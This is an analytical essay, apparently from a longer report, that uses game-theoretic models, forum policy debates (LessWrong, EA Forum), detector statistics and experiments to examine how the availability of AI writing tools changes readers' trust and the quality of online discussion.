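A second example from Immorlica and colleagues shows how easily a sincere writer may come to use AI. Someone writing an email chooses between two styles. The right one is worth 5 points and the wrong one −10. Careful thought always finds the right style but subtracts 4 points, which leaves 1. An AI suggestion subtracts only 1 point and is right nine times in ten, which leaves 2.5 on average. The writer therefore takes the suggestion and accepts more mistakes. Sincere writers on a forum are also likely to use AI if choosing their words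 takes most of the effort.

AI use among sincere writers is more likely to stay low when most of the work is finding things out, as with the delivery vans. But readers can also use such details to catch a bluff, so both conditions hold only where nobody can check an invented figure. The conditions fit claims about a shop's takings last winter better than claims about traffic that everyone can see from their windows.

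### Who bears the loss?

A reader on this forum is no worse off, by his own measure, as bluffing becomes easier. Heeding a post is worth 0 to him on average whether *k* is 4 or 2.4. Uninformed writers also get 0 throughout. Only the informed writers lose, with their payoff falling from 2.67 each to 0. Similarly, in the letter example, strong students lose because they are hired less often, while the employer is no worse off.

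A reader gains little from the benefits his attention brings to other people. His vote on the street closure affects everyone but will rarely decide the outcome, so he has little reason to consider the town's interest when he decides whether to read, and the town can lose as a result.

Suppose that one of two plans is better and that each resident votes for one of them. A resident who heeds no post picks the better plan 55% of the time. One who heeds a post picks it 70% of the time, allowing for the occasional bluff. If two thirds of residents heed a post, each resident is right with probability 0.55 + 2/3 × 0.15 = 0.65. For a committee of five whose members err independently, the probability that at least three are right is

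10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵,

where *p* is now the probability that one member is right.

| | Readers heed 67% | Readers heed 40% | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One resident is right | 65% | 61% | 55% |
| Majority of 5 is right | 76% | 70% | 59% |
| Majority of 101 is right | Nearly 100% | 99% | 84% |

The committee loses 6 percentage points while the share of bluffs stays at 5%, and another 11 if the forum goes silent. The partial loss of attention hardly affects a large group, because its many members' errors tend to cancel out, but silence harms both groups.

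However, residents who read the same post do not err independently. Suppose everyone sees a single post. Those who heed it are right 72% of the time if it is sincere and 32% of the time if it is a bluff, which averages 70%. The committee's accuracy again falls from 76% to 70%. But the majority of 101 is right about 95% of the time whether residents heed the post 67% or 40% of the time. When the post is sincere, even 40% is almost always enough for the majority to be right. When it is a bluff, fewer residents follow it, which protects the group. So in a large group, inattention can do no harm to the decision until it drives the informed writers away.

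The committee cannot solve the problem by resolving to read more. If its members heeded every post and bluffs stayed at 5%, they would be right 84% of the time. But every uninformed writer would then gain by bluffing, so bluffs would rise above 5%.

The calculation also assumes that a better plan exists. Under Scudder's standard of fair consideration, residents lose part of their say in the decision when their sincere posts go unread, even if reading them would not have changed the majority's vote.

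### When trust comes in degrees

In the bluffing game, a reader either heeds a post or skips it. The employer in Vaccari's model of job applications can respond by degrees, rating each applicant at the average ability of everyone who sends the same kind of application. One possible equilibrium resembles the forum. Strong applicants write by hand, some weak applicants use AI to match their standard, and the other weak applicants do not try. This equilibrium holds only if standing out would take a strong applicant more effort than the extra recognition is worth.

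A rating that follows the average can fall only if the mix of applicants gets worse, so cheaper imitation must bring in more imitators. In Vaccari's formula, the share of strong applicants among those who send the shared application equals

*a weak applicant's cost of sending it* / *the value to that applicant of being taken for strong*.

If the cost is 95% of the value, 5% of the senders are weak. If the cost falls to 60% of the value, 40% of them are weak, and the employer trusts the application less. Once the ratio of cost to value falls to the share of strong applicants in the population, every weak applicant sends an application.

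Readers who adjusted their trust to each post in this way would therefore see more AI text as bluffing became easier, and contamination would account for much more of the harm. Which model fits a forum better depends on what the reader is deciding. The bluffing game applies to all-or-nothing choices that do serious harm if wrong, such as signing a petition or citing a figure in a formal objection. It doesn't fit the decision of how far to believe a post, which is a matter of degree. Opening a post is a yes-or-no choice, but opening a bluff wastes only a minute, and that loss is hardly nineteen times the value of a good post.

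Vaccari also counts the effort that people save, so a shared application may be better overall than a perfectly informative one if the saved effort outweighs the harm from the employer's mistakes. A group that deliberates in order to judge well would have to save a great deal of effort to make up for worse decisions.

### When readers can search for quality

*An Attention Economy Model of Co-Evolution Between Content Quality and Audience Selectivity* (Chujyo, Okada and colleagues, 2026) describes providers who each produce one item, with either high or low effort, and earn the same amount for every view. Readers have time for only some of the items. They can make an effort to search for the good ones or pick at random. Over time, providers and readers copy whichever choice is doing better.

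When both kinds of content persist alongside some searching, the low-effort share is

*cost of searching* / (*number of items a reader has time for* × *extra value of a good item*).

One case that Chujyo and colleagues simulate has 20 providers and 100 readers. Each reader has time for 10 items. A good item adds 3 more to a reader's utility than a poor one, and searching subtracts 2. Low-effort items make up 2/30, or about 7%, of the total. Fewer than 4% of readers search, but that is enough to keep the other providers working hard.

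The formula does not include the providers' costs, so within limits, making low-effort content cheaper relative to good content leaves its share unchanged, as in the bluffing game. But attention rises here, whereas it falls in the bluffing game. If the difference in cost doubles, the share of readers who search also doubles, from 3.7% to 7.5%. Searching rewards only careful providers, so more readers must search to keep those providers going when care becomes relatively more expensive. On the bluffing forum, heeding a post can reward either kind of writer, so readers must heed posts less often when bluffs become cheaper.

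Chujyo and colleagues tentatively suggest that generative AI could raise the search cost by giving readers more material to go through. In the same example, raising this cost from 2 to 6 would increase the low-effort share of content to 20% and slightly reduce the share of readers who search, from 3.7% to 3.2%. Above 15, the only stable outcome would be a forum full of posts, all of them low-effort, where nobody searches. In this model, harder searching reduces attention but also spreads poor content, so it does not explain how attention could fall while AI use stays rare.

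In the model of academic publishing in *AI-Augmented Research*, using AI to read can cause harm even when nobody uses it to write papers. If readers rely on AI summaries and the AI's answers change little enough in response to disagreement, those answers can dominate the literature.

### Readers who differ, and readers in the laboratory

Bluffs stay at 5% only because every reader has the same payoffs. In practice, a shop owner might stop reading when 2% of posts are bluffs, and a retired neighbour only at 8%. If readers' limits are spread evenly between those two figures, the wariest readers stop first as bluffing gets easier, and those who remain tolerate more bluffs. As *k* falls from 4 to 2.4, AI text stays rare, with bluffs rising only from 4% to 5.6% of posts, while attention falls as before from 67% to 40%.

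Some readers are now worse off too. A reader whose limit is 8% is no longer indifferent, and his average gain from each post he heeds drops from 0.5 to 0.3.

AI use can stay rare while attention collapses only if all readers tolerate few bluffs and differ little in how many they tolerate. If their limits are instead spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a third of posts are bluffs when *k* is 4, and half are when *k* is 3. By then all the uninformed writers are posting, so lowering *k* further has no effect. Half of the readers still heed posts, the informed writers stay, and the forum never goes silent, but half of its posts are AI-written.

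The constant share also assumes that people reason about each other's payoffs as the theory requires. Research on crime has tested this assumption in a game with the same structure. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, points out that many field studies did not find less crime where punishment was higher. A mixed equilibrium could explain this, because harsher punishment leads inspectors to check less often and the crime rate does not change.

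Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tried this with 196 people in a laboratory in Leipzig. In each of 30 rounds, some participants could steal from one another while others decided whether to inspect them. A thief gained 5 points from a theft and, if caught, lost 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. An inspector gave up 5 points to inspect and received 10 for uncovering a theft. In theory, people should steal half the time under either punishment, and heavier punishment should only reduce how often inspectors check, from 83% of the time to 20%.

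People stole less when the punishment was heavy, and inspectors also changed their behaviour, but less than the theory predicted. When the punishment was light, there was too little inspection and too much theft.

Making bluffs easier has the same effect as making the punishment for cheating lighter, because both make cheating more attractive. If forum members behave like these participants, bluffs will rise above 5% as they get easier, and readers will not become wary enough to prevent the rise. Attention would then fall less than the bluffing game predicts, and more of the damage would come from the AI text itself. The participants also knew the payoffs and learned after every round what the person they were matched with had done. Forum readers seldom find out whether a post they heeded was a bluff, so they have far less information for deciding how wary to be.

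## What prevents the harm or reverses it?

The commitment game ends in silence because the reader gets nothing from AI text, cannot recognise it until he has spent time reading it, and meets the writer only once. The bluffing game adds the assumption that a chatbot gives the most help to people who have nothing to say. These assumptions often fail in real forums, so there is good reason to doubt that availability does much harm everywhere.

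### AI text that is worth reading

In the commitment game, if AI text were worth as much to the reader as the writer's own text, the reader would keep reading and be no worse off than before AI. The writer would be slightly better off, and nobody would need to know who wrote what.

In *How much of a post are you comfortable for AI to write?*, NickLaing (2026) asked the title question to members of the EA Forum, where people in the effective altruism movement discuss how to do the most good. One member answered that what matters is the content. Another thought that AI did not yet write well enough, but still cared more about ideas and impact than about who wrote the final words.

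That position is most convincing when the writer gives the chatbot information the reader lacks. A resident who types in her van counts and asks for four clear paragraphs gets a post worth about as much as one she wrote herself. If she types only that she wants the high street closed, she gets a post any neighbour could have generated.

Even a well-informed AI text may have nobody behind it who believes its claims and can explain them. In *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, TsviBT (2025) imagines two people who think differently about a question but publish identical texts. TsviBT argues that readers should treat the texts differently, because readers also want to know what the author believes, ask follow-up questions, and remember later whether the author was right. An author who publishes a claim stakes some reputation on it.

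TsviBT also gives an example about gossip. David hears from Carol that Alice is a liar and from Bob that she is a cheat, and concludes that people should shun her. If Carol and Bob both got their information from Eve, David has only one witness, but he can find this out only by tracing each claim back to the person who made it. A claim that a chatbot put into a post may not trace back to any person.

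Knowing where a contribution came from matters more in some cases than in others. Residents can judge a general argument for pedestrian streets without knowing its source. But if a post under the baker's name accepts a closure from ten o'clock, the council needs to know that the baker really would accept it. Otherwise, it may plan a compromise that nobody has offered.

A person can still make an AI's words their own by taking responsibility for them, as a minister does for a speech that an aide drafted. Some people in NickLaing's thread would accept AI drafts on that condition, but in practice posters don't always meet it. Jeff Kaufman, another member, said he had written careful replies to posts, only to learn that the posters hadn't checked the AI's output and didn't mean what they had posted.

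People disagree partly about whether AI authorship is evidence against an essay's content. In the thread *midtermist12's quick takes*, a member of the EA Forum asked whether learning that AI wrote an essay is like learning that it is set in Comic Sans, a typeface many people find silly, or like learning that its author is Francesca Gino, a behavioural scientist accused of falsifying data. Better AI prose will remove the problem if it is only a matter of style. But if AI authorship is a reason to doubt the content, readers will keep discounting well-written AI text until somebody vouches for it.

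### Cheaper checking

Readers who could check a post in seconds would have less need to guess who wrote it. *AI-Augmented Research*, the model of academic publishing in which readers sort authors by reputation, shows what this would take. An author's reputation *r* is the probability that the author's papers are correct. A reader gains *V* by using a correct paper and loses *D* by using an incorrect one. Checking a paper costs *c* and reveals whether it is correct. The reader's average payoff is

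- 0 from ignoring the paper,
- *rV* − (1 − *r*)*D* from trusting it without a check, and
- *rV* − *c* from checking it and using it only if it is correct.

Checking is better than ignoring when *r* is above *c*/*V*, and better than trusting when *r* is below 1 − *c*/*D*. When writing gets easier, more papers compete for the same hours of attention, so *c* rises and the range of *r* in which checking is the best choice shrinks.

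Easier checking counteracts the harm from easier writing. If writing and checking both take half as much effort, readers treat every author as they did before AI. The table applies the model's formulas to a case where an incorrect paper does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, and reputations are spread evenly.

| | Ignored | Checked | Trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | Below 35% | 35–82% | Above 82% |
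| Writing takes half the effort | Below 51% | 51–74% | Above 74% |
| Writing and checking both take half | Below 35% | 35–82% | Above 82% |
| Writing takes half, checking a quarter | Nobody | Everybody | Nobody |

In the model, an author whose papers are right 45% of the time loses all her readers when only writing gets easier, and gets them back when checking catches up. How fast each gets easier is an assumption, not an estimate from data.

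Checking has probably become easier for some claims on the town's forum than for others. A chatbot that searches the web can quickly check a bus timetable or a quoted court case. It can't confirm how many vans stopped outside the bakery on a Tuesday in March if only one person counted them. Chatbots therefore help least with checking first-hand reports, which they are also least able to supply.

*AI-Augmented Research* separately shows how errors shared by AI-written papers, a case of contamination, can mislead readers. Suppose readers ask an AI what most papers conclude instead of reading them. Careful papers are right 80% of the time, independently of each other, while papers that copy one AI's answer are all right or all wrong together. If that answer is wrong, the summary is still right as long as fewer than 37.5% of papers copy it. At 30%, correct papers make up 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the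 total. At 40%, they make up only 48%, and the summary repeats the mistake. Even readers who had all their attention back could be misled this way if they relied on such summaries.

### Help for sincere writers

In the bluffing game, informed writers can keep posting if AI reduces their effort as well as the bluffer's effort, *k*. For example, when *k* is 1.5, an informed writer whose effort is 4 stops posting, but she continues if AI reduces her effort to 2.4.

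AI may bring in people who were silent before. Suppose a resident knows the street well but writes English as a second language, so a post takes her 7 units of effort instead of 4. Before AI, readers heeded two posts in three, so a post was worth 6.67 to her on average, less than the effort it took, and she stayed quiet. With AI's help, her effort falls to 4, while *k* falls from 4 to 3. Readers now heed only half of the posts, so a post is worth 5 to her on average, but she gains 5 − 4 = 1 and therefore posts. Her native English-speaking neighbours lose influence, and their payoff falls from 2.67 to 1.

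NickLaing describes a French Canadian who used to be too nervous to write in English. He now writes his ideas as bullet points, has AI turn them into a draft, and edits the draft, partly because the AI often makes slightly different arguments from his. Another member lists writers who lack confidence in their English, and writers who would otherwise never post, among the main people who benefit.

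These are members' opinions and one second-hand story, so they don't show how many people AI has brought into discussions. They do show that someone with limited English has to choose between making errors, which some readers forgive, and using AI to polish the prose, which can make other readers distrust it. In the comments on *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (Tremlett and Francis, 2026), a member called titotal said that readers who notice unexplained AI prose naturally assume it is spam, which is a pity when the writer only used AI to translate. Another member would rather read a second-language writer's own thoughts with a few grammatical errors than have an AI mix in ideas that aren't the writer's.

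### Repeated contact, reputation and questions

The writer in the commitment game posts AI text for a gain of only 0.5 because she has nothing to lose afterwards. Neighbours, however, usually meet again. Suppose each exchange may lead to another, and a reader who finds he has read AI text never reads that writer again. Posting AI text then gains her 0.5 now but loses her 5 in every later exchange, so she does better to keep writing her own text if the chance of another exchange is above one in eleven. If the reader recognises AI text only one time in ten, even after reading it, that chance has to be above one half. Silence also remains an equilibrium, so repeated contact is better at protecting a discussion that is going well than at reviving one that has stopped.

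Reputation extends this to writers who may never meet the same reader twice. If a neighbour who spots an invented figure tells the others, the writer loses all of them as readers. A participant in *[Pitch] Narrowed Any*, a 2026 discussion of a proposed change to the programming language Swift, similarly noted that people who bluff to win an argument often get caught and face consequences. The participant expected the project's rules to allow AI help with posts as long as people take personal responsibility for the result.

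Newcomers have no reputation to lose, so readers have less reason to trust them. A forum could show a newcomer's first three posts only to a moderator, who checks that they are sincere. In the commitment game, a writer loses 5 on each post that readers don't see, so the newcomer would be down 15 after three. She would need three more posts, seen by readers, to make up the loss, and would come out ahead only from her seventh post on. The resident who counted the vans has only one thing to report, so under this rule she wouldn't post.

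Readers favoured known names before chatbots existed. *AI-Augmented Research* cites an experiment by Huber and colleagues (2022), in which referees judged the same paper under different names. The share who recommended rejecting it was 23% when the paper listed only its Nobel laureate co-author, 48% when it listed no author, and 65% when it listed only the junior co-author. If AI text makes readers rely more on names, newcomers will be at a greater disadvantage.

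Such protection can exclude much more than AI writing. In October 2026, moderators of r/opensource, a Reddit forum for software whose code is public, banned projects that use AI or are made with it. As Zorz (2026) reports in *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them*, they also required projects to be at least a year old with about three contributors, and posters to have Reddit accounts at least a year old with significant contributions. One member had maintained a package for nine years without any AI, but no longer qualified because nobody else worked on it. The moderators told people who do not speak English to find another community, because moderators cannot tell AI translation from AI writing.

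Another moderator objected to the language rule. *Reddit's open-source AI ban is punishing the independent developers* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the moderators promised to revisit the rules after the backlash but had not settled the matter by 27 October. People mostly use r/opensource to present projects, so the case shows who may lose access to a forum, not what happens to argument among those who remain. The nine-year maintainer lost access without using AI, but the moderators were reacting to AI projects that people had actually posted, so his loss wasn't due to the availability of AI alone.

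Asking questions can partly substitute for knowing a writer's reputation, and readers can do it even when the writer has no track record. If someone asks the resident which mornings she counted, she can answer from memory, while a bluffer has to invent an answer that fits the rest of the post. Her answer is also a mental proof that she knows the street. A grantmaker in NickLaing's thread prefers applications that people write themselves, because otherwise he finds it hard to tell an applicant's reasoning from a chatbot's. But he tends to speak with applicants on calls or in person, so he doesn't depend on the text alone.

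In the same thread, a member used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to draft a comment arguing that AI is just an efficiency tool and that words are only a way of delivering ideas. He said openly that Claude had helped. NickLaing asked whether he really believed the argument or whether the AI had shifted his view. The member replied, this time in his own words, that he had been "wrong and influenced by Claude". Without the question, other members would have gone on arguing with a position he did not quite hold.

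Asking and answering questions takes time, though, and a bluffer on a forum can paste each question into a chatbot. A live conversation leaves less time for that, but it excludes people who work in the evenings and is harder for people who are shy or still learning the language. Newcomers also face most of the questions if neighbours take regular members on trust.

### Rules as commitment devices

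The writer in the commitment game cannot commit to writing her own text, but a forum rule might hold her to it. Suppose that moderators reject a share *d* of AI posts before anyone reads them, and never reject a human post. If the reader reads what gets through, AI text brings her 6(1 − *d*) − 0.5 on average, and her own text still brings her 5. She prefers her own text once *d* is above 1/12, so a rule that misses most AI text can still save the discussion. If moderators also reject 5% of human posts, *d* has to be above 1/6.

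Bluffers are harder to deter because they have nothing of their own to post instead, but even a small penalty helps. In the bluffing game at *k* = 2.5, readers heed 42% of posts. If a bluffer also faces a 10% chance of a ban, which he counts as a loss of 5, his effective *k* rises to 3 and readers can heed 50%. Bluffs still make up 5% of posts, so a moderator who counted them would see no improvement.

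LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, has tried two kinds of rule, and so has the EA Forum.

| Policy | What it requires of writers | How moderators enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong, 2025 | At least a minute of work per 50 words of AI-assisted text, no unverified claims, no typical chatbot style | By judgement and with a detector, mostly consistently for new members only |
| LessWrong, March 2026 | Labelled blocks for text that AI wrote or substantially edited | The detector, now stricter, also rejects existing members' posts if they have too much unlabelled AI text |
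| EA Forum, May 2026 | A statement at the top of posts with AI-written text | By judgement, with help from a detector |
| EA Forum, July 2026 | No statement | A detector labels each post by its level of AI writing |

LessWrong's 2025 policy tried to restore the effort behind a post by asking writers to spend at least twenty minutes on a thousand words. This removes much of the temptation to use AI for anyone who obeys, but readers can't see how long a writer spent. The moderators admit in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* that the ban on chatbot style amounted to a ban on AI writing, and that they enforced it very inconsistently on existing members.

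The 2026 policy instead tries to let readers tell the texts apart. It still allows light AI editing, as well as AI help with research if the writer then uses her own words. The moderators took much of their reasoning from TsviBT's essay. They add that publishing somebody else's words misinforms readers about what the writer believes, whether or not a chatbot can have beliefs. If a reader asks a writer why she is so confident of a claim, she should not have to answer that she didn't write it.

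Neel Nanda, an AI researcher and long-standing member, objected that the policy treats very different kinds of AI help alike. He often dictates a full draft, has an AI clean it up in his own style, and edits the result. He expected readers to assume that text in a labelled block was worthless, and would rather have broken the rule or published elsewhere than label some of his most popular posts. He proposed a scale showing how much AI had contributed. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the site, answered that such a scale would not preserve testimony, because a reader of a half-AI post still couldn't tell which reported experiences were real. Nanda then offered to state that he stood by every word. Habryka replied that people, including many respected members, are bad at judging whether they stand by every word of their own posts.

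The moderators told Nanda that his posts were fine, and the detector gave them a score of zero. This settled his case, but he pointed out that the rule as written still seemed to cover his posts. A newcomer who reads the rule strictly might label a similar post or not write it, while a well-known member can ask the moderators. Other members complained that they missed the labelled blocks because these looked so much like ordinary text, and labels that readers miss can't help them decide what to read.

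Tremlett and Francis wanted the EA Forum neither to ban AI writing nor to leave it entirely to readers' votes. They rejected a ban because AI helps some writers express their ideas, and some readers don't mind AI text. But they thought relying on votes alone would waste readers' time, since many AI posts look worth reading but contain few ideas or none. One member answered that readers can skim such posts and vote them down. That works if skimming reveals the problem, but Tremlett and Francis describe posts whose emptiness becomes clear only on closer reading.

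Another member, Owen Cotton-Barratt, worried that a statement at the top would look like a warning, and that people might choose worse ways of writing to avoid it. Tremlett replied that he had partly meant to discourage people slightly from using AI for the final draft. Brad West objected to basing the rule on wording. Such a rule exempts someone who accepts a chatbot's false findings and writes them up by hand, but not someone who checks every claim and lets AI phrase them.

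We can be less sure that such rules change what people expect than that they remove posts. In the commitment game, a rule restores discussion only if the reader believes it works and the writer knows that the reader believes this. Public enforcement against well-known members would help establish these beliefs, but LessWrong's earlier leniency towards them would not. A detector also protects readers only until people learn to evade it, and the EA Forum lets authors see their label before they publish, which could help them learn.

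In August, Szell (2026) announced that only humans may use datasci.social, a social media server, after sign-up attempts by AI bots rose by more than 1,000% within weeks. He added that the rule would not stop the bots but was now explicit. The rule may still affect people. A member who would have used a bot for convenience now knows that the others object, and one who wouldn't has some reason to think that other members feel the same way.

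The EA Forum's experience suggests that conscientious people respond most to a rule that is hard to enforce. During the two months when the Forum relied on authors' own statements, some people who had used no AI, or had used it only for research, added statements they didn't need. Others posted low-effort AI text and claimed they had edited it substantially and stood behind it. That claim takes a few seconds to write, so readers could learn little from it about who had done the work. The automatic labels make it harder to mislead readers this way, but Tremlett and Francis do not report whether members now read unlabelled posts more closely.

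## How could the effect of availability be told apart from the effect of AI text itself?

If a forum bans AI text and its members then read more closely, nobody can be sure why. The ban may have reduced contamination by removing AI posts that wasted members' time, or it may have undone an availability effect by changing what members expect from the human posts that were there all along.

### Three versions of one discussion

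Let *Y*(*a*, *u*) stand for the quality of a discussion, for instance the share of residents who end up favouring the better plan for the high street. *a* is 1 if AI writing tools exist and everybody knows it, and 0 if they do not exist. *u* is the share of posts that AI wrote. Then

*availability effect* = *Y*(1, 0) − *Y*(0, 0), and

*contamination* = *Y*(1, *u*) − *Y*(1, 0).

The two effects add up to *Y*(1, *u*) − *Y*(0, 0), the total change since AI arrived, leaving substitution aside. Suppose that 65% of residents favoured the better plan before AI, and 57% do now that AI writes a fifth of the posts. If 61% would favour it with AI available but unused, each effect accounts for 4 of the 8 points. If that figure is instead 65%, AI text caused the whole drop, and if it is 57%, expectations did. A researcher can observe only the 65% before AI and the 57% now, which are consistent with all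 three cases.

Researchers can almost never observe the middle figure, *Y*(1, 0), because the people whose reading and writing they want to measure also choose *u*. Studying forums where use happens to be zero does not solve this, because use can be zero for opposite reasons. Members of a close-knit village forum may be ashamed to post AI text, while on a silent forum nobody posts anything. Comparing each forum with its own past would make availability look harmless on the village forum and very harmful on the silent one.

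Forcing use to zero causes a different problem, because members who know that nobody can post AI text have no reason to be wary, and the discussion is close to *Y*(0, 0) again. To observe *Y*(1, 0), a researcher has to stop people using AI while leaving others with their usual reasons to expect it. That expectation may not last. In the bluffing game, for example, readers who found out that there were no bluffs would heed every post. In a short experiment, a researcher can therefore observe a state that a real forum would soon leave.

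Substitution can happen even if nobody posts AI text, so it must be handled separately. To measure the effect of expectations alone, a researcher must keep the same people in both versions of the discussion, which is easy in a laboratory but hard on the open web.

### Obstacles outside the laboratory

ChatGPT became available almost everywhere at once, leaving few comparable forums without it. Comparing one forum before and after the launch picks up everything else that changed, and can produce false "effects" like those Ibrahim and Zaki found at dates before ChatGPT existed. Comparing topics that chatbots handle well with topics they handle badly would mix several effects, because a chatbot that can write a good post about bus routes can also answer questions about them. The topics where readers have most reason to suspect AI writing are therefore also those with the most AI text and the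 most people asking a chatbot instead of the forum.

Readers also respond to the AI use they think they see, which may have little to do with actual use. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, placed undisclosed AI agents among the members of online group chats. The 786 participants did no better than chance at telling AI teammates from human ones. They relied on signs such as fast, fluent or scripted-sounding replies, which were only weakly related to who was human. A computer analysis of the same conversations could distinguish AI from human members very accurately. A researcher could therefore measure actual use well and still know little about what participants had reacted to.

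Data from a helpline in India come close to showing that beliefs about AI use can change while actual use stays near zero. In *Are you an AI?*, Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) examined 75,777 WhatsApp conversations between people in crisis and trained human counsellors, who are not allowed to use AI without the helpline's permission. The share of conversations in which the client voiced a suspicion of AI rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025.

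The availability of AI may not be the only cause of the rise in suspicion. The helpline opens many conversations with automated messages, which some clients may have mistaken for a counsellor's, and a few counsellors may have secretly used AI. Suspicion was also associated with slow, repetitive or impersonal replies, which counsellors may send more often when they are busy. Suspicion also does not amount to harm by itself. Counsellors reassured the client in 84% of cases, and just over half of those clients became less suspicious. The setting differs from a forum too, because a person in crisis wants one attentive listener, while a resident on a forum is weighing many people's reasons. The case is therefore better evidence that suspicion can grow without local AI use than that suspicion harms deliberation.

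Suspicion can also come from AI text that people have read elsewhere. A resident who reads many machine-written shopping guides may become wary of posts on a forum that has no AI text. This counts as an availability effect for the forum, because its own *u* is zero, but she might not be wary if AI text were rare everywhere. The claim that AI can do harm when few people use it could therefore mean that few people use it on this forum (the weak version) or that few people use it anywhere (the strong version). Evidence from one forum with little AI text supports only the weak version.

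### How to measure AI use

An experimenter who supplies the AI tool can log every use. In other studies, researchers rely on what writers admit, on detectors that judge single texts, or on statistics about a large body of text.

Suppose that AI wrote 50 of a forum's 1,000 posts. A detector that catches 80% of AI posts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones would flag, on average, 40 AI posts and 9.5 human posts. The total of 49.5 is close to the true 50 only because the 10 AI posts it misses nearly equal the 9.5 false alarms. Nearly one in five flagged posts is human, while about 1% of the unflagged posts (10 of 950.5) are AI-written. With the same detector, these proportions would be very different if the true share of AI posts changed.

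| True share of AI posts | Posts flagged | Flagged posts that are human | Passed posts that are AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 100% | 0% |
| 5% | 5% | 19% | 1% |
| 20% | 17% | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 41% | 1% | 17% |

If the researcher knows the detector's error rates, the true share is

(*share flagged* − *false alarm rate*) / (*share of AI posts caught* − *false alarm rate*).

If a detector catches 80% of AI posts, wrongly flags 1% of human posts, and flags 4.95% of all posts, the estimated AI share is (4.95 − 1) / (80 − 1) = 5%. Researchers can find the false alarm rate fairly easily by running the detector on posts from before ChatGPT. The catch rate is harder to find because it depends on which chatbots people use and how much they edit. If the detector catches only 40% of AI posts, it flags 2.95% of all posts, and a researcher who still assumes 80% will estimate an AI share of about 2.5%,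 half the true share.

Error rates also differ between writers. Liang (2026), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, tested seven early detectors and found that they wrongly flagged more than half of the English essays by non-native speakers but were nearly perfect on essays by American eighth-graders. When ChatGPT was asked to rewrite its own college admission essays in more literary language, the highest detection rate among the detectors fell from 100% to 13%. Newer detectors may do better, but a set of posts classified as human can still include posts by careful AI users and lack posts that second-language writers wrote themselves. If a researcher applied a detector with this bias only to recent posts, second-language writers would seem to have left the forum.

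Liang also developed a way to estimate the share of AI text without judging any single text. It compares how often words occur in human writing, in AI writing and in the body of text under study. If a word occurs in 1% of human sentences, 20% of AI sentences and 2% of a forum's sentences, AI wrote about (2 − 1) / (20 − 1) ≈ 5% of the forum's sentences. The real method combines many words, such as "meticulous", which became about 35 times as likely to occur in a sentence of the peer reviews for ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference.

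In tests on mixtures of human and AI reviews from such conferences, Liang's estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the true share. That is accurate enough to distinguish 5% from 20%, but not always 1% from 3%. The method also cannot pick out the human posts for separate study.

### Why a clean subset is not enough

Even a perfect detector of AI text would not isolate the availability effect. Suppose a forum has 100 human posts and each reader opens 20 posts at random. If 60 AI posts that look like the human ones are added, readers still open 20 posts each, but a human post's chance of being opened falls from 20% to 12.5% because the AI posts crowd it out. A researcher who deletes every AI post from the data will still find that the human posts have lost over a third of their readers, and may mistake this contamination for readers becoming wary.

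AI text can also change what people write next. In an experiment on discussion groups (Møller, Romero and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*), conversation became worse after AI text appeared in a thread, even among people who were not using the tools. Removing the AI-assisted comments from the data would still leave the poorer human replies.

Crowding has little effect when AI text is rare. If AI text made up 5% of the posts in the example, a human post's chance of being opened would fall only from 20% to 19%. On such a forum, *Y*(1, *u*) is probably close to *Y*(1, 0), unless a few AI posts do unusual damage. So if researchers can show that use is low, they can learn about the effect of availability without a perfect experiment.

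### Where is AI text rare?

AI text is now common on the open web. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* reports an analysis by the marketing agency Graphite, which ran three detectors on a sample of 55,400 English-language articles and lists published between January 2020 and March 2026. The share of new articles that were mostly AI-generated reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years, and has stayed at around half since early 2025.

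These figures include pages that nobody reads, and "mostly AI-generated" includes articles in which AI only assisted with most of the text. An article written to attract search traffic also has little in common with a resident's post about parking. Still, the figures show that forum members now come across plenty of AI text elsewhere, so the strong version of the claim, in which few people use AI anywhere, no longer applies.

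The amount of AI text varies across moderated settings. Liang estimated that peer reviews contained almost no AI text before ChatGPT and that the share then rose sharply at machine learning conferences, but found no significant increase in reviews for the *Nature* family of journals over the same early period. Peer reviews are closer to deliberation than web articles are, because reviewers give reasons meant to inform a joint decision. Liang also found AI-assisted text in consumer complaints, job advertisements, and press releases from companies and the United Nations. Rare use is therefore plausible in some communities with strong norms, but it has to be measured in each one, and an estimate from the first year or so after ChatGPT may no longer hold.

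Published posts may include little AI text even when many submissions are written by AI. If AI wrote 30 of 100 submissions and moderators removed 27 of those, readers would see 3 AI posts among 73, or about 4%. The moderators would still have to deal with all 30, and any delay this caused for human writers would result from actual AI use.

### All-human text with different expectations

The cleanest design keeps the text the same and changes only what people expect. The town could invite residents to write about the street closure at the library, on computers without internet access. Half of the readers, chosen at random, would learn how the library had supervised the writing, and the other half would learn only that residents had written the posts. Since both groups would read the same posts, any difference in how closely they read would come from what they knew.

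In a second comparison, the town would tell half the writers before they start that their readers will know no AI was available, and tell the other half that their readers will not know. If the second half wrote shorter or less careful posts, they would be responding to the suspicion they expected from readers. To find the effect on the group's judgement, the town would have to run whole discussions under each condition and compare the plans the groups chose. News of the supervision might also make the posts seem more official, so readers in the comparison group should hear about supervision unrelated to AI.

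An experiment from November 2026 contains half of this design. In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) had 221 students discuss Thanksgiving memories in nine online threads over four days. The consent form told everyone that AI agents might take part. No agents joined three of the threads, yet 61% of respondents there believed that at least one participant was AI, about the same share as in the other threads. These three threads are a rare direct observation of *Y*(1, 0), where people expect AI text but none is present.

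In the other six threads, agents with ordinary display names could reply after every two human comments. Comparing these threads with the all-human ones estimates the effect of contamination, which was mostly beneficial. The share of participants who got no reply fell from 63% to 27% with generic agents, and to 21% with agents modelled on real Reddit users. The students' own posts also covered a wider range of ideas. But people in the threads with generic agents replied less to each other, with 0.35 replies per person instead of 0.48.

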